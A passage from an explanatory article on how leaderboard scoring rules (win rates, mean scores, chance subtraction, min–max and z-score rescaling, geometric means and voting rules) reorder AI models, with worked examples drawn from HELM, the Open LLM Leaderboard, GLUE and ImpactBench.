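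| Near-copies of B on the list | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

With three copies on the list, B overtakes A, even though the copies contain no new information about A or B. B has the higher mean accuracy, but adding models can also help a model with the lower mean. In an example from Perlitz and colleagues, one model scores 10, 10 and 10 on three tests and another scores 12, 12 and 8, so the second wins two of the three comparisons. If a model that scores 9 on every test is added, the two are tied on total wins. A second such model would put the first one ahead, although its average is lower.

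Perlitz and colleagues conclude that a developer could lift a model to the top of the ranking by also submitting many models almost equal to it. They don't expect anyone to do this on purpose, but a company with a big model family can gain an advantage unintentionally. Developers commonly release a new model in several sizes, trained in similar ways, and the largest tends to be better than the smaller ones at everything.

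A model's siblings don't always help it, though. Without Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 2.0 Flash would tie Llama 4 Maverick for second place on HELM Long Context. Flash Lite beats Flash on summarization but loses to Maverick on every task, so including it helps Maverick.

HELM's ranking also depended on how datasets were grouped, which has nothing to do with the models' abilities. HELM combined some datasets into a single scenario and averaged their scores before comparing models, so averages decided some of the wins. Suppose one model wins on two datasets out of four and its rival wins on the other two, so they are tied. If the designer merges the first two datasets into one scenario, the rival has two wins out of three. Merging the last two instead would favor the first model. In the HELM data, the estimated chance that a pair of models at the top would switch places fell from 22 to 14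 percent when models were compared on each dataset separately.

The formula also skipped missing results. A model with win rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on three datasets averages 0.6. If its developer leaves out the third result, the model averages 0.9 and ranks above a rival with 0.8 on all three. A plain average that skips missing scores has the same weakness.

Comparisons are useful when no other data is available, as when people judge which of two answers they prefer. But Perlitz and colleagues point out that HELM's datasets already gave each model an absolute score. The win rate converted these scores into comparisons to put them on a common scale. This discards the size of each gap between models, which a user may well want to know.

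### Arrow's theorem for benchmarks

Other ways of combining rankings run into related trouble. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, distinguish *cardinal* rules, which use the scores themselves, from *ordinal* rules, which use only the order of the models on each benchmark. Mean accuracy is cardinal. Mean win rate and the Borda count are ordinal. They then adapt a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. In their version, no ordinal rule can meet all four of these conditions:

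- Non-dictatorship: there is no single benchmark that always imposes its order on the overall ranking.
- Pareto efficiency: if one model beats another on every benchmark, it also ranks higher overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each benchmark, whichever other models are on the list.
- Universality: there are at least three benchmarks, and the rule gives a ranking for every list of three or more models and every possible combination of orders.

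Mean win rate violates independence but meets the other three conditions. For example, it satisfies Pareto efficiency because if B beats C on every benchmark, then B also beats every model that C beats, as well as C itself, so B must have more wins.

Designers can give up a different condition of the theorem, as pairwise majority does. It ranks one model above another if it wins on more benchmarks, so the order of any two models doesn't depend on the others, but the results can form cycles. Designers can also use the scores themselves. The plain average meets the independence condition, and the theorem doesn't apply to it because it uses the size of the scores and not just their order.

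Zhang and Hardt argue that cardinal rules, such as averaging, have a different drawback because they need scores that are comparable across benchmarks. A benchmark with an unusually wide range of scores can almost determine the overall ranking by itself. Even when the scales are similar, averaging rewards gains on the benchmarks where progress is easiest.

They illustrate the failure of independence with three models and nine tasks. The models finish in this order:

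- On tasks 1 to 4, model 1 is first, model 2 second and model 3 third.
- On tasks 5 to 7, model 2 is first, model 3 second and model 1 third.
- On tasks 8 and 9, model 3 is first, model 1 second and model 2 third.

Model 1 has two wins on each of the first four tasks, none on the next three and one on each of the last two, for a total of ten. Model 2 also has ten, so the two tie for first place, ahead of model 3 with seven.

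Now a fourth model joins. On the first four tasks it finishes between models 2 and 3. On the next three it again comes directly below model 2, ahead of models 3 and 1. On the last two it comes last. The original three models keep their order on every task, but their totals change:

| Model | Wins among three models | Wins over the newcomer | Wins among four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
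| Model 2 | 10 | 9 | 19 |
| Model 3 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Model 4 | – | – | 10 |

Model 2 beats the newcomer on all nine tasks and model 1 beats it on only six, so model 2 is now alone in first place. The newcomer broke the tie even though it is worse than model 2 on every task, like a near-copy of B in the three-model table.

Zhang and Hardt include the model itself when they divide by the number of models, so their win rates have denominators of 27 and 36, where the formula at the start of this section would give 18 and 27. This doesn't affect the models' ranking. They print 17/36 as the new win rate of model 1, but the correct value is 16/36. Four models form six pairs, so nine tasks produce 54 wins, which matches the corrected total of 16 + 19 + 9 + 10. Their conclusion still holds, and the correction increases model 2's lead by one win.

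Arrow's theorem and this example show that such reversals can happen, but not how often. Zhang and Hardt measured their frequency on real leaderboards.

### HELM's return to the mean

In March 2025, Stanford CRFM launched HELM Capabilities, a leaderboard with 22 models and five benchmarks, and ranked the models by mean score. CRFM said in its announcement that it had abandoned mean win rate because the result depends on which models are compared and is sensitive to small score differences that reverse the order of models on a benchmark.

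The objection to averaging unlike metrics still partly applied. Four of the five benchmarks report a share of correct or compliant answers. The fifth, WildBench, tests dialogue and uses other language models to rate each response from 1 to 10. The Stanford team rescaled these ratings to run from 0 to 1 before averaging. The team also considered saturation when it chose the benchmarks, so even under win rates, tiny gaps near the maximum score would probably have been less of a problem than on an older leaderboard.

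With the mean, a high score on one benchmark could again make up for lower scores on others. Gemini 2.0 Flash came first with 0.679, mainly because of a high score on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second with 0.674, although it had the best scores on both MMLU-Pro, which tests general knowledge, and GPQA, which tests graduate-level reasoning. Palmyra-X-004 was best at following instructions and DeepSeek v3 at dialogue. According to the announcement, low Omni-MATH scores also pulled down the overall ranks of GPT-4o and an older Claude model. Under win rates, the size of Gemini's lead in mathematics would have mattered only if it changed how many models Gemini beat.

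HELM entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, and no longer adds evaluations to its leaderboards. New models will therefore no longer change the win rates on HELM Classic and HELM Lite, but those rates still depend on which models were listed when the evaluations stopped.

### How many tasks would a developer have to train on?

Win rates have an advantage that HELM's reasons for dropping them leave out. A developer can raise a model's score on a benchmark by including the benchmark's own questions in its training data. Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tasks a developer would need to treat in this way to reach the top of a leaderboard. They took each model in turn, found the smallest sufficient number of tasks under each rule, and reported the median over all the models:

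| Rule | MMLU, 57 subjects, 22 models | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks, 4,507 models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

A typical developer needs to train on 28 percent of the MMLU subjects under the mean and 78 percent under win rates. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the win-rate figure is 92 percent. Many of the models on the second list are variants from the same developer, but keeping only the best model from each of the 718 developer accounts left the medians largely unchanged.

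In the three-model table, C could take the lead on mean accuracy by improving on just one benchmark. A perfect score on U1 would raise its average to 83.8, well ahead of B, because the 70-point gain would make up for its deficits everywhere else. Under win rates, the same perfect score would give C only two more wins, and C would need to place first on three benchmarks to overtake A. A leader's advantage under win rates is spread over many benchmarks, so a challenger has to beat it on many of them.

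The gap between averaging and counting wins is smaller for models already close to the top, whose developers have the most to gain. On MMLU, training on at most five subjects would be enough to put three of the 22 models (14 percent) first under the mean and one (5 percent) first under win rates, though the confidence intervals overlap widely. On BIG-Bench Hard, the shares are about 1 percent and 0.5 percent.

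Gordienko and colleagues also prove that, under mean win rate, finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, because standard optimization software found exact solutions for both leaderboards, even with thousands of models.

All these numbers depend on the assumption that training on a task raises the model's score to the maximum and never lowers its scores on other tasks. Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that this favors the developer, because real training on leaked questions may raise the score by less and may lower scores on other tasks. The assumption matters more for the mean than for win rates. A smaller gain raises the mean by proportionally less, so the developer would need to train on more tasks, but it raises the win rate just as much as long as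 the model still comes first. With realistic gains, the difference between the rules might therefore be narrower than in the table.

The study's measure also counts only the tasks, not the points the developer must gain on each. To win under win rates, C needs first place on three benchmarks, but those can be S1, S2 and S3, where gains totaling 7.8 points are enough. To lead on mean accuracy, C needs to improve on only one benchmark, but by more than 39 points. Win rates therefore make it harder to reach the top through one large improvement and easier through many small ones. Gordienko and colleagues suggest extending their analysis by limiting the total size of the gains. Their measure also doesn't cover the tactic Perlitz and colleagues describe, in which a developer adds near-copies to the list without any training.

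## Does putting benchmarks on a common scale solve it?

Rescaling each benchmark before averaging looks like a compromise between averaging scores and counting wins. Like win rates, it puts benchmarks on a similar scale, but it keeps some information about the size of the gaps between models. How well this works depends on which two raw scores the designer maps to 0 and 1.

Let *x* be a model's raw score, *L* the score that becomes 0 and *U* the score that becomes 1. The rescaled score is

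*x*′ = (*x* − *L*) / (*U* − *L*)

*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) attributes this approach to BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. It notes that the upper end can be harder to choose than the lower one, where random guessing is an obvious candidate. Four common rescalings use this formula with different ends:

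| Rescaling | Score that becomes 0 | Score that becomes 1 | Rescaled value of one raw point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting chance | the chance rate *c* | a perfect score | 1/(1 − *c*) |
| Min–max | the lowest score on the list | the highest score on the list | 1/(highest − lowest) |
| Z-score | the models' mean score *μ* | *μ* + *σ*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the models' scores | 1/*σ* |
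| Division by a reference | 0 | the reference score *r* | 1/*r* |

Subtracting *L* lowers every model's score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect their order. Dividing by *U* − *L* can change the order because it multiplies the benchmark's weight by 1/(*U* − *L*). A normalized average is therefore a weighted average of the raw scores, plus a constant. In an experiment with synthetic scores, *What are the best systems?* (2022) multiplied the scores on one task by 2. By the paper's measure, this produced an error of more than 90 percent in the ranking by mean score, while a method based only on ranks was unaffected.

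### Subtracting chance on the Open LLM Leaderboard

The best-documented case is the Open LLM Leaderboard, on which Hugging Face tested open models under identical conditions. The first version averaged raw scores from six benchmarks, which Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard v1* lists as ARC (grade-school science), HellaSwag and Winogrande (commonsense reasoning), MMLU, TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) and GSM8K (grade-school math).

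Those scores had different floors. In Hugging Face's published results, GSM8K scores run from 0 to 88.2, but Winogrande scores run only from 47.2 to 91.5, because each Winogrande question has two options and a model that guesses gets about half of them right. GSM8K could therefore separate models by about twice as many points. If Winogrande had been rescaled so that guessing scored zero, its top score would have been 83 and the two ranges would have been almost equal. But these are extremes among thousands of models and don't show how far apart the leaders were.

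Hugging Face replaced all six benchmarks in June 2024. Its launch post, *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, gave three reasons. Models were reaching human baseline scores on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC. Some developers had trained on data that included GSM8K or TruthfulQA questions. Some benchmarks also had errors. MMLU contained mistakes in its answers, and the GSM8K test stopped reading a model's answer at the first colon, which penalized wordy models.

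The team also began subtracting chance performance. Hugging Face's *Scores Normalization* sets out the procedure:

1. Take the chance rate *c* to be 1 divided by the number of answer options, or 0 if the model has to write its own answer.
2. If the model's score is below *c*, set it to 0.
3. Otherwise, compute (*x* − *c*)/(1 − *c*) and multiply by 100.
4. If the benchmark has subtasks, do this for each subtask and average the results.

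For example, a model that answers 60 percent of four-option questions correctly gets 46.67. One raw point is worth 1/(1 − *c*) rescaled points, so questions with fewer options have more weight:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Options | Rescaled points per raw point |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | knowledge of many subjects | 10 | 1.11 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 4 | 1.33 |
| MuSR | long puzzles, in three subtasks | 2, 3 or 5 | 2, 1.5 or 1.25 |
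| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 reasoning and language tasks | varies | varies |
| MATH Level 5 | competition mathematics | none | 1 |
| IFEval | following explicit instructions | none | 1 |

Within MuSR, one raw point on the two-option murder mysteries offsets 1.6 points on the five-option puzzles about where objects are. Few people would choose that rate based on how much each skill matters. The launch post acknowledges that subtracting the chance score effectively changes each benchmark's weight.

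There is still a good argument for rescaling scores, which is that subtracting chance gives zero the same meaning on every benchmark. A raw score of 25 on GPQA may reflect no knowledge at all, whereas a raw score of 25 on MATH means the model solved a quarter of the problems. Hugging Face noted that raw averages made MMLU-Pro look harder than GPQA, although most models at the time were close to guessing on GPQA.

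The post illustrates the effect on rankings with two invented models. One scores 0 on an open-ended test and 52 on a two-option test, for a raw average of 26. The other scores 10 and 40, for an average of 25. The post gives their rescaled averages as almost 0 and 5, which puts the second model ahead. Under the documented procedure, 52 becomes 4 and 40 becomes 0, so the first model's average is 2 rather than almost 0, and the second's is still 5.

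The order reverses only because the rescaling rule turns scores below chance into 0. Without that rule, the second model's 40 would become −20 and its average −5, and the first model would have a bigger lead than before. The rule is defensible, since a 40 on a two-option test is probably an unlucky run of guesses. But it corrects only for bad luck, so a model that guesses on all 500 questions of a two-option test would average about 1.8 rescaled points instead of 0.

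This rescaling gives saturated benchmarks slightly more weight if they are multiple choice. In the three-model table, suppose S1, S2 and S3 have four options per question, while U1 and U2 are open-ended. The averages become 76.9 for B, 74.1 for A and 68.7 for C. The combined effective weight of the saturated benchmarks rises from 15 to 19 percent, and B's lead over A shrinks from 2.9 to 2.7 points. A would overtake B only if the chance rate on the saturated benchmarks exceeded 85 percent, which is far above the rate on any ordinary multiple-choice test.

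The floor could put A ahead, which the extra weight can't do. If U2 had two options per question and the other four benchmarks were open-ended, A's 20 and B's 41 would both become 0. A would then lead by 70.7 to 69.4, because they would tie on the test where B does far better.

### Rank changes and the end of the leaderboard

Some models moved as many as 59 places between the two versions of the leaderboard, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, a news article about the overhaul. Hugging Face changed all the benchmarks along with the scale, so that number doesn't measure the effect of subtracting chance. Five models from the old top ten were also in the new one, including Qwen2-72B-Instruct, which came first on the new leaderboard with an average of 43.02.

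A later correction, unrelated to rescaling, shows how easily ranks move on such a long list. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes regrading the MATH answers of all 3,751 models submitted up to then, because the old software had marked many correct answers wrong when they were in an unexpected format. MATH scores rose by 4.66 points on average, which adds less than one point to an average of six benchmarks. But the gains were uneven: DeepSeek models' MATH scores almost tripled, and many models rose 200 places or more in the overall ranking, although the top four stayed the same.

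The leaderboard stopped taking submissions on March 13, 2025, when it listed 4,576 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the leaderboard's creators said it had become obsolete because its six benchmarks didn't assess the reasoning and agentic abilities that models were gaining. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page now lists it among archived projects, with more than 11,000 models evaluated since 2023. The same team's later guidebook, *What is model evaluation about?*, lists MATH, one of the harder benchmarks brought in as replacements in 2024, among those that have suffered from saturation or contamination.

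### Min–max and z-scores

With min–max rescaling, the best model on each benchmark gets 1 and the worst gets 0. *TML-Bench* (2026), which compares AI agents on data-science competitions, uses it because the competitions have different metrics, some of which count errors, so that lower is better. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report on a model for tabular data, uses it for the same purpose. The three invented models get these scores:

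| Model | S1 | S2 | S3 | U1 | U2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.775 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.14 |

A overtakes B, as it does under win rates. Raw scores on the saturated benchmarks span 1.5 to 3 points, and min–max scaling stretches each range to the full scale. A's half-point lead over B on S2 becomes a third of the scale. One point on S2 now offsets 14 points on U2 or 21 points on U1, and the combined effective weight of the saturated benchmarks rises from 15 percent under the plain average to 78 percent. Without those benchmarks, B would lead A by 0.94 to 0.50.

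If S2 had 1,000 questions, only 15 correct answers would separate the top of its scale from the bottom. The smaller this gap is, the more min–max scaling magnifies it, even if it is mostly noise.

The rescaled scores also depend on which models are on the list. If A and B were alone, each would get 1 on every benchmark it won and 0 on every benchmark it lost, so min–max would be the same as counting wins, and A would lead by 0.8 to 0.2. If a weak fourth model instead joined the original three, with 60 on each saturated benchmark, 30 on U1 and 20 on U2, it would greatly widen the range of scores on the saturated benchmarks, and the gap between A and B would be a smaller share of that range. B would rise to 0.96 and A would stay at 0.80, so B would be first again.

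Z-scores use the spread of all the models instead of the two extremes. *Absolute Ranking* (2024), a paper on comparing optimization algorithms, gives the formula as

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

A model with *z* = 1 is one standard deviation above the average of the listed models. The three invented models have average z-scores of 0.54 for A, 0.48 for B and −1.01 for C, so A is first again. One point on S2 offsets about 14 points on U2, roughly as it does under min–max scaling.

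Every benchmark has the same spread after this rescaling, but the effective weights are still unequal. The three models' z-scores happen to be 1.07, 0.27 and −1.34 on each of S1, S2 and S3. The average counts this pattern three times, and the saturated benchmarks have a combined effective weight of 80 percent. *ScoringBench* (2026), which compares models for tabular data, reports a ranking by average z-score alongside one based on ranks, so that readers can see whether the choice changes which models rank highest. That comparison is useful, but agreement between the two rankings offers little reassurance about saturated benchmarks, because both methods exaggerate small gaps.

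Fixing the ends of the scale in advance prevents new models from moving it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses two reference scores for each benchmark. The lower one represents a model the developers want at least to match, and the upper one represents a stronger model that is their current target. They don't cut off results outside this range, and they warn that aggregate scores are directly comparable only if the scores use the same references.

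Fixing the ends of the scale doesn't help if the two reference scores are too close together. If the two reference models scored 96 and 96.5 on S2, a model that scored 94 would get −4. It would need scores of 1 on four other benchmarks to bring its total back to zero.

### Division by a reference score

The fourth method divides each raw score by *r*, the score of a reference on the same benchmark. The reference may be a person, an older model or one of the models on the list. Each raw point is then worth 1/*r*, so the benchmarks on which the reference scores lowest get the most weight. Researchers who test AI on Atari video games use human scores in a related way.

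Dividing by human scores therefore usually does little for saturated benchmarks. People get about 95 percent on HellaSwag, so one raw point there is worth about 1.05 times as much as before. On a test where the human reference scored 35 percent, a raw point would be worth almost three times as much. The danger comes from the hardest benchmarks, because if the reference scored 2 percent on one of them, a model that scored 20 percent would get a normalized score of 10, enough to outweigh its results on all the others.

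The choice of reference can also decide which model wins. Suppose model X scores 80 and 20 on two benchmarks, and model Y scores 40 and 35:

| Reference | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Y's scores | (80/40 + 20/35)/2 = 1.29 | 1 |
| X's scores | 1 | (40/80 + 35/20)/2 = 1.13 |

Each model wins when the other is the reference. A point on the second benchmark is worth about 1.14 times as much as a point on the first when Y is the reference, but four times as much when X is, because X scored so low on the second. With X as the reference, Y's 15-point lead on the second benchmark therefore outweighs its 40-point deficit on the first.

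The ranking in the three-model table also depends on the reference model. If C is the reference, the averages are 1.23 for B, 1.14 for A and 1 for C, and the saturated benchmarks have an effective weight of only 5 percent. If A is the reference, B still leads with 1.19, but C passes A by 1.03 to 1 because U2 scores are now divided by A's low score, which gives C 1.75 on that benchmark.

### The dispute over computer benchmarks

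Computer engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s. They compared machines by running a set of test programs on each and dividing the results by those of a reference machine. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, showed that the arithmetic mean of such ratios can rank the machines differently depending on which one is the reference. They recommended the geometric mean instead:

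*G* = (*x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₘ)^(1/*m*)

Dividing every score by a reference model's score on the same benchmark divides each model's geometric mean by the same number, the geometric mean of the reference scores. The choice of reference therefore can't change the ranking. X has a geometric mean of 40 and Y has 37.4, so X's is 1.07 times as high as Y's whichever of them is the reference.

The main objection came from Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*. Smith argued that the real measure of a computer is how long it takes to do a given amount of work. In one of his examples, three computers run two programs:

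| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 1 second | 10 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Program 2 | 1,000 seconds | 100 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Total time | 1,001 seconds | 110 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Geometric mean of the times | 31.6 seconds | 31.6 seconds | 20 seconds |

The first two computers have the same geometric mean, although the second takes about a ninth as long to run both programs. Smith also reworked an example from Fleming and Wallace's paper, in which one program makes up 60 percent of the work and another 40 percent. The processor with the longest weighted average time (38) had the best weighted geometric mean (23). He wrote that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". He proposed adding up the times first and dividing by the reference afterward, so that the choice of reference can't change the order either.

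The dispute went on for decades. *Confusion by All Means* (Iqbal and John, 2010) reported that many researchers had criticized the geometric mean but that SPEC, which publishes standard computer benchmarks, still used it. SPEC's graphics group defends the choice with an example in which a system scores 1 on one test and 100 on another. A 10 percent improvement on the first test raises the arithmetic mean by 0.1 percent, and the same improvement on the second raises it by 10 percent. The geometric mean rises by about 5 percent in both cases.

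Mashey (2005), in *Summarizing performance is no mean feat*, tried to settle the dispute by separating two purposes. Someone who knows which programs a computer will run, and how often, can work out the total time. Someone who doesn't know can treat the test programs as a sample from a larger population and estimate how two machines typically compare. Mashey defended the geometric mean for the second purpose. A computer architecture text, *Choosing the Right Mean*, accepts that the geometric mean doesn't depend on the reference machine but faults it for failing to predict running time.

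Smith's method applies to an AI leaderboard under the same conditions as the defense of the plain average. The scores must be success rates, and the user must weight them by the mix of tasks. Dividing the result by a reference then changes only the units.

Mashey's argument is harder to apply here, because leaderboards don't sample their benchmarks from a defined population of tasks. Hugging Face, for instance, picked its six benchmarks for quality, reliable metrics, lack of contamination and interest to its users. The geometric mean also has its own exchange rate, under which a rise from 1 to 2 percent on one benchmark makes up for a fall from 80 to 40 percent on another. Its consistency across references is no reason to think this rate is right.

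### What a common range leaves undecided

A common range doesn't settle the questions of commensurability and compensability that Reynolds raises. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a gain of ten rescaled points on GPQA meant answering 7.5 more graduate-level science questions correctly per hundred. The same gain on IFEval meant following ten more instructions per hundred, such as an instruction to include a certain keyword. None of the four formulas accounts for how much either improvement matters to a user, or whether the user would trade one for the other.

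In the leaderboard's first results, Llama-3-70B-Instruct came second with an average of 36.67, despite scoring only 4.92 on GPQA. That score corresponds to 28.7 percent correct on questions where guessing gets 25 percent. Its other five scores averaged 43, which offset the low GPQA score. Before instruction training, the same model scored 19.67 on GPQA, and Hugging Face wondered whether the training had damaged its expert knowledge. The team recommended that readers who cared mainly about what a model knows look at the separate scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA.

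## How often does the ranking change when the scoring rule changes?

The reversals described so far came from invented scores or from a few leaderboards. Several studies that looked more widely suggest that a new scoring rule usually preserves the broad order of a list but often rearranges models that are close together.

A ranking can change because of a new scoring rule, a different set of models or benchmarks, or luck. These causes are easy to separate in the three-model table but can be hard to separate on a real leaderboard.

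### Diversity and sensitivity

Zhang and Hardt, who adapted Arrow's theorem to benchmarks, tested how unstable rankings are on 18 leaderboards. Seven average scores and eleven count wins. They calculated the *diversity* and *sensitivity* of each leaderboard.

Diversity measures how much the tasks disagree about the order of the models. For *n* tasks and *m* models, add up each model's ranks over all the tasks, and let Σ be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their mean. Then

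diversity = 1 − 12Σ / (*n*²(*m*³ − *m*))

The diversity is 0 if every task ranks the models identically and close to 1 if the rankings are unrelated. In the three-model table, the rank totals are 7 for A, 9 for B and 14 for C, so Σ is 26 and the diversity is 0.48, but it would be 0 without U2.

Sensitivity is the largest change in the final ranking that an irrelevant alteration can cause. For leaderboards that average scores, Zhang and Hardt replace part of a task's answer key with random answers. This pulls every model's score toward the chance rate in the same proportion, so the gaps between models shrink but their order on that task should stay the same. If a share *α* of the answer key stays intact, a gap of *d* points becomes *αd*, which affects the ranking just as multiplying the task's weight by *α* would. In effect, they searched for the unequal weights that would change each ranking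 most.

If 70 percent of U2's answer key were random, A's 21-point deficit there would shrink to 6.3 points. A leads B by a combined 6.5 points on the other four benchmarks, so A would move into first place.

Zhang and Hardt let a task's weight fall to about 1 percent of its original value. These are their results for three of the seven leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Tasks | Models | Diversity | Pairs of models that swap | Largest move by one model |
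|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 100 | 0.82 | 54% | 85 places |
| GLUE | 9 | 87 | 0.16 | 11% | 62 places |
| SuperGLUE | 8 | 28 | 0.13 | 12% | 9 places |

On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the worst weights found swapped slightly more pairs of models than a random shuffle would. GLUE's ranking was much steadier overall, but one model could still move 62 places. Across the leaderboards that average scores, including artificial ones added for comparison, diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with the share of swapped pairs and 0.77 with the largest move by any one model.

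This relationship is partly arithmetic. If every task ranks the models identically, no set of weights can change the order, so a leaderboard with no diversity has no sensitivity either. Real leaderboards in the experiments also had this trade-off between diversity and sensitivity, and none did better than a straight line drawn between a leaderboard of identical tasks and one of random scores.

These are worst cases, which no sensible designer would choose. A milder test let no task lose more than half its weight, since two reasonable people could easily disagree by a factor of two about how much a benchmark matters. The search still found weights that reversed the order of 13 percent of model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard and moved one model 45 places.

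For the eleven leaderboards that count wins, Zhang and Hardt ranked the top fifth of the models separately, then looked for the weaker models whose addition would change that order most. On more than half of these leaderboards, the additions could move a leading model at least half the length of the shortened list. On one leaderboard, which automatically scores the aesthetics of computer-generated images, the top fifth is five of 26 models. Adding weaker models could reverse the order of four of the ten pairs among those five and move one model two places. The correlations with diversity were lower for the leaderboards that count wins, at 0.61 and 0.50, perhaps because Zhang and Hardt had to estimate missing scores.

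### Voting rules on GLUE and SuperGLUE

To isolate the effect of the rule, a study has to keep the results and the list of models fixed. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *VOTE'N'RANK*, did this with published results for 30 systems on GLUE, 22 on SuperGLUE and 7 on VALUE, a collection of video-and-language tasks. They compared the ranking by mean score with rankings by several voting rules:

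| Rule | What it rewards | Top seven shared with the mean, GLUE | Top seven shared with the mean, SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | outranking other systems | 7 | 6 |
| Dowdall | high places, with 1 point for first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on | 6 | 6 |
| Copeland | beating more systems on a majority of tasks than it loses to | 6 | 6 |
| Minimax | having no heavy defeat against any single system | 6 | 5 |
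| Plurality | coming first on the most tasks | 6 | 4 |

The scoring rules mostly place the same systems near the top, and on GLUE the same system came first under all of them. The order of the top systems varies more from rule to rule. The seven leading systems on GLUE had means between 90.48 and 91.18, so small changes in their scores could reorder them.

The human baseline moved furthest, from 15th on GLUE by mean score to second under plurality and Dowdall. It ranked higher under these rules because it had the best results on several tasks, including two that involve judging whether one sentence follows from another. On SuperGLUE, it ranked first under Copeland, plurality and Dowdall. The human results were uneven, and these rules reward first places or majorities more than an average does.

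Rofin and colleagues also published correlations between the full rankings, some of them close to zero or negative, but these figures are doubtful, and the overlaps in the table are a safer guide. On SuperGLUE, for example, Borda and the mean share six of the top seven systems and all of the bottom seven. With that much overlap among 22 systems, Kendall's rank correlation must be at least 0.27, but the published figure is 0.24.

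In the same study, 10 of the 22 systems on SuperGLUE could become unbeaten in pairwise majority votes if someone chose the task weights to suit them. The language model T5 could do so if two of the tasks had half the weight each and the others had none.

Grouping the measures differently can change the ranking even when the weights stay the same. In a separate experiment, Rofin and colleagues trained seven language models on GLUE and assigned weights of 0.4 to performance, 0.3 to computing cost and 0.3 to social bias. DeBERTa had the best average performance, but a weighted Borda count put DistilBERT first. A two-step count, which ranked the models within each group of measures before combining the groups, put ALBERT first.

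Another approach, proposed by Colombo and colleagues in *What are the best systems?*, is to rank models by the Kemeny consensus, the order that contradicts the individual benchmarks as little as possible. In the three-model table, the order A, B, C contradicts the benchmarks only twice, because U2 puts both B and C above A. The order B, A, C contradicts them five times. The consensus therefore puts A first, as win rates do. Finding the consensus is computationally hard when there are many models, so Rofin and colleagues left the method out. They note that researchers often approximate it with a Borda count.

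The voting rules also differ in how often adding a system changes the order of those already ranked. Rofin and colleagues started with two randomly chosen systems, added the others one at a time and counted how often an addition changed the order of the original two. On GLUE, the order changed about eight times per run under Borda, three times under Copeland and never under the mean.

### Weights and omissions in ImpactBench

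*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), a recent leaderboard, shows the effect of more ordinary scoring choices. It tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations, using 809 behavioral measures drawn from 26 benchmarks. Of the measures, 460 check whether a model does something beneficial, such as helping a student reason, and 349 check whether it avoids something harmful, such as encouraging emotional dependence.

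The researchers calculated each model's pass rate in two ways. One gives every conversation equal weight, and the other gives every benchmark equal weight. The order on beneficial behavior was the same both ways. On avoiding harm, part of the order changed:

| Model | Equal weight per conversation | Rank | Equal weight per benchmark | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4 | 1 | 63.3 | 1 |
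| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3 | 2 | 58.5 | 4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3 | 3 | 58.6 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6 | 4 | 59.3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8 | 5 | 55.9 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 50.5 | 6 | 47.1 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 49.9 | 7 | 48.0 | 6 |

The last three models kept their places. Neither weighting is obviously right. KORA and the Stanford Taxonomy supply 183 of the 349 harm measures, so they make up more than half of the first score. They make up 8 percent of the second score, which weights all benchmarks equally. But under that weighting, a benchmark with a single harm measure, based on six conversations per model, counts as much as the Stanford Taxonomy with its 109 measures.

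Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also left out one benchmark at a time. Terra leads Luna by 0.2 points on beneficial behavior, but leaving out either KORA or the Stanford Taxonomy put Luna ahead. Terra leads by 2.1 points on avoiding harm, and it stayed ahead whichever benchmark they left out.

Noise helps explain the difference. The researchers estimated it by resampling the existing measures 10,000 times and recalculating the scores each time. The 95 percent interval for Terra's lead on beneficial behavior ran from −1.3 to 1.7 points, so the data couldn't separate the two models even before KORA was removed. We can therefore learn little about KORA from the fact that they swapped places without it. On avoiding harm, the interval ran from 0.4 to 3.8 points, which favors Terra. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they leave out the variation from rerunning the conversations or the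 automated judge.

Luna's fall from second to fourth on avoiding harm is harder to interpret. Under equal benchmark weights, it trails Grok by 0.1 points and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.8, and the researchers give no intervals for those gaps. The change of weights clearly eliminated Luna's lead over both models, but it is uncertain whether Luna is really behind either of them.

### When benchmarks agree

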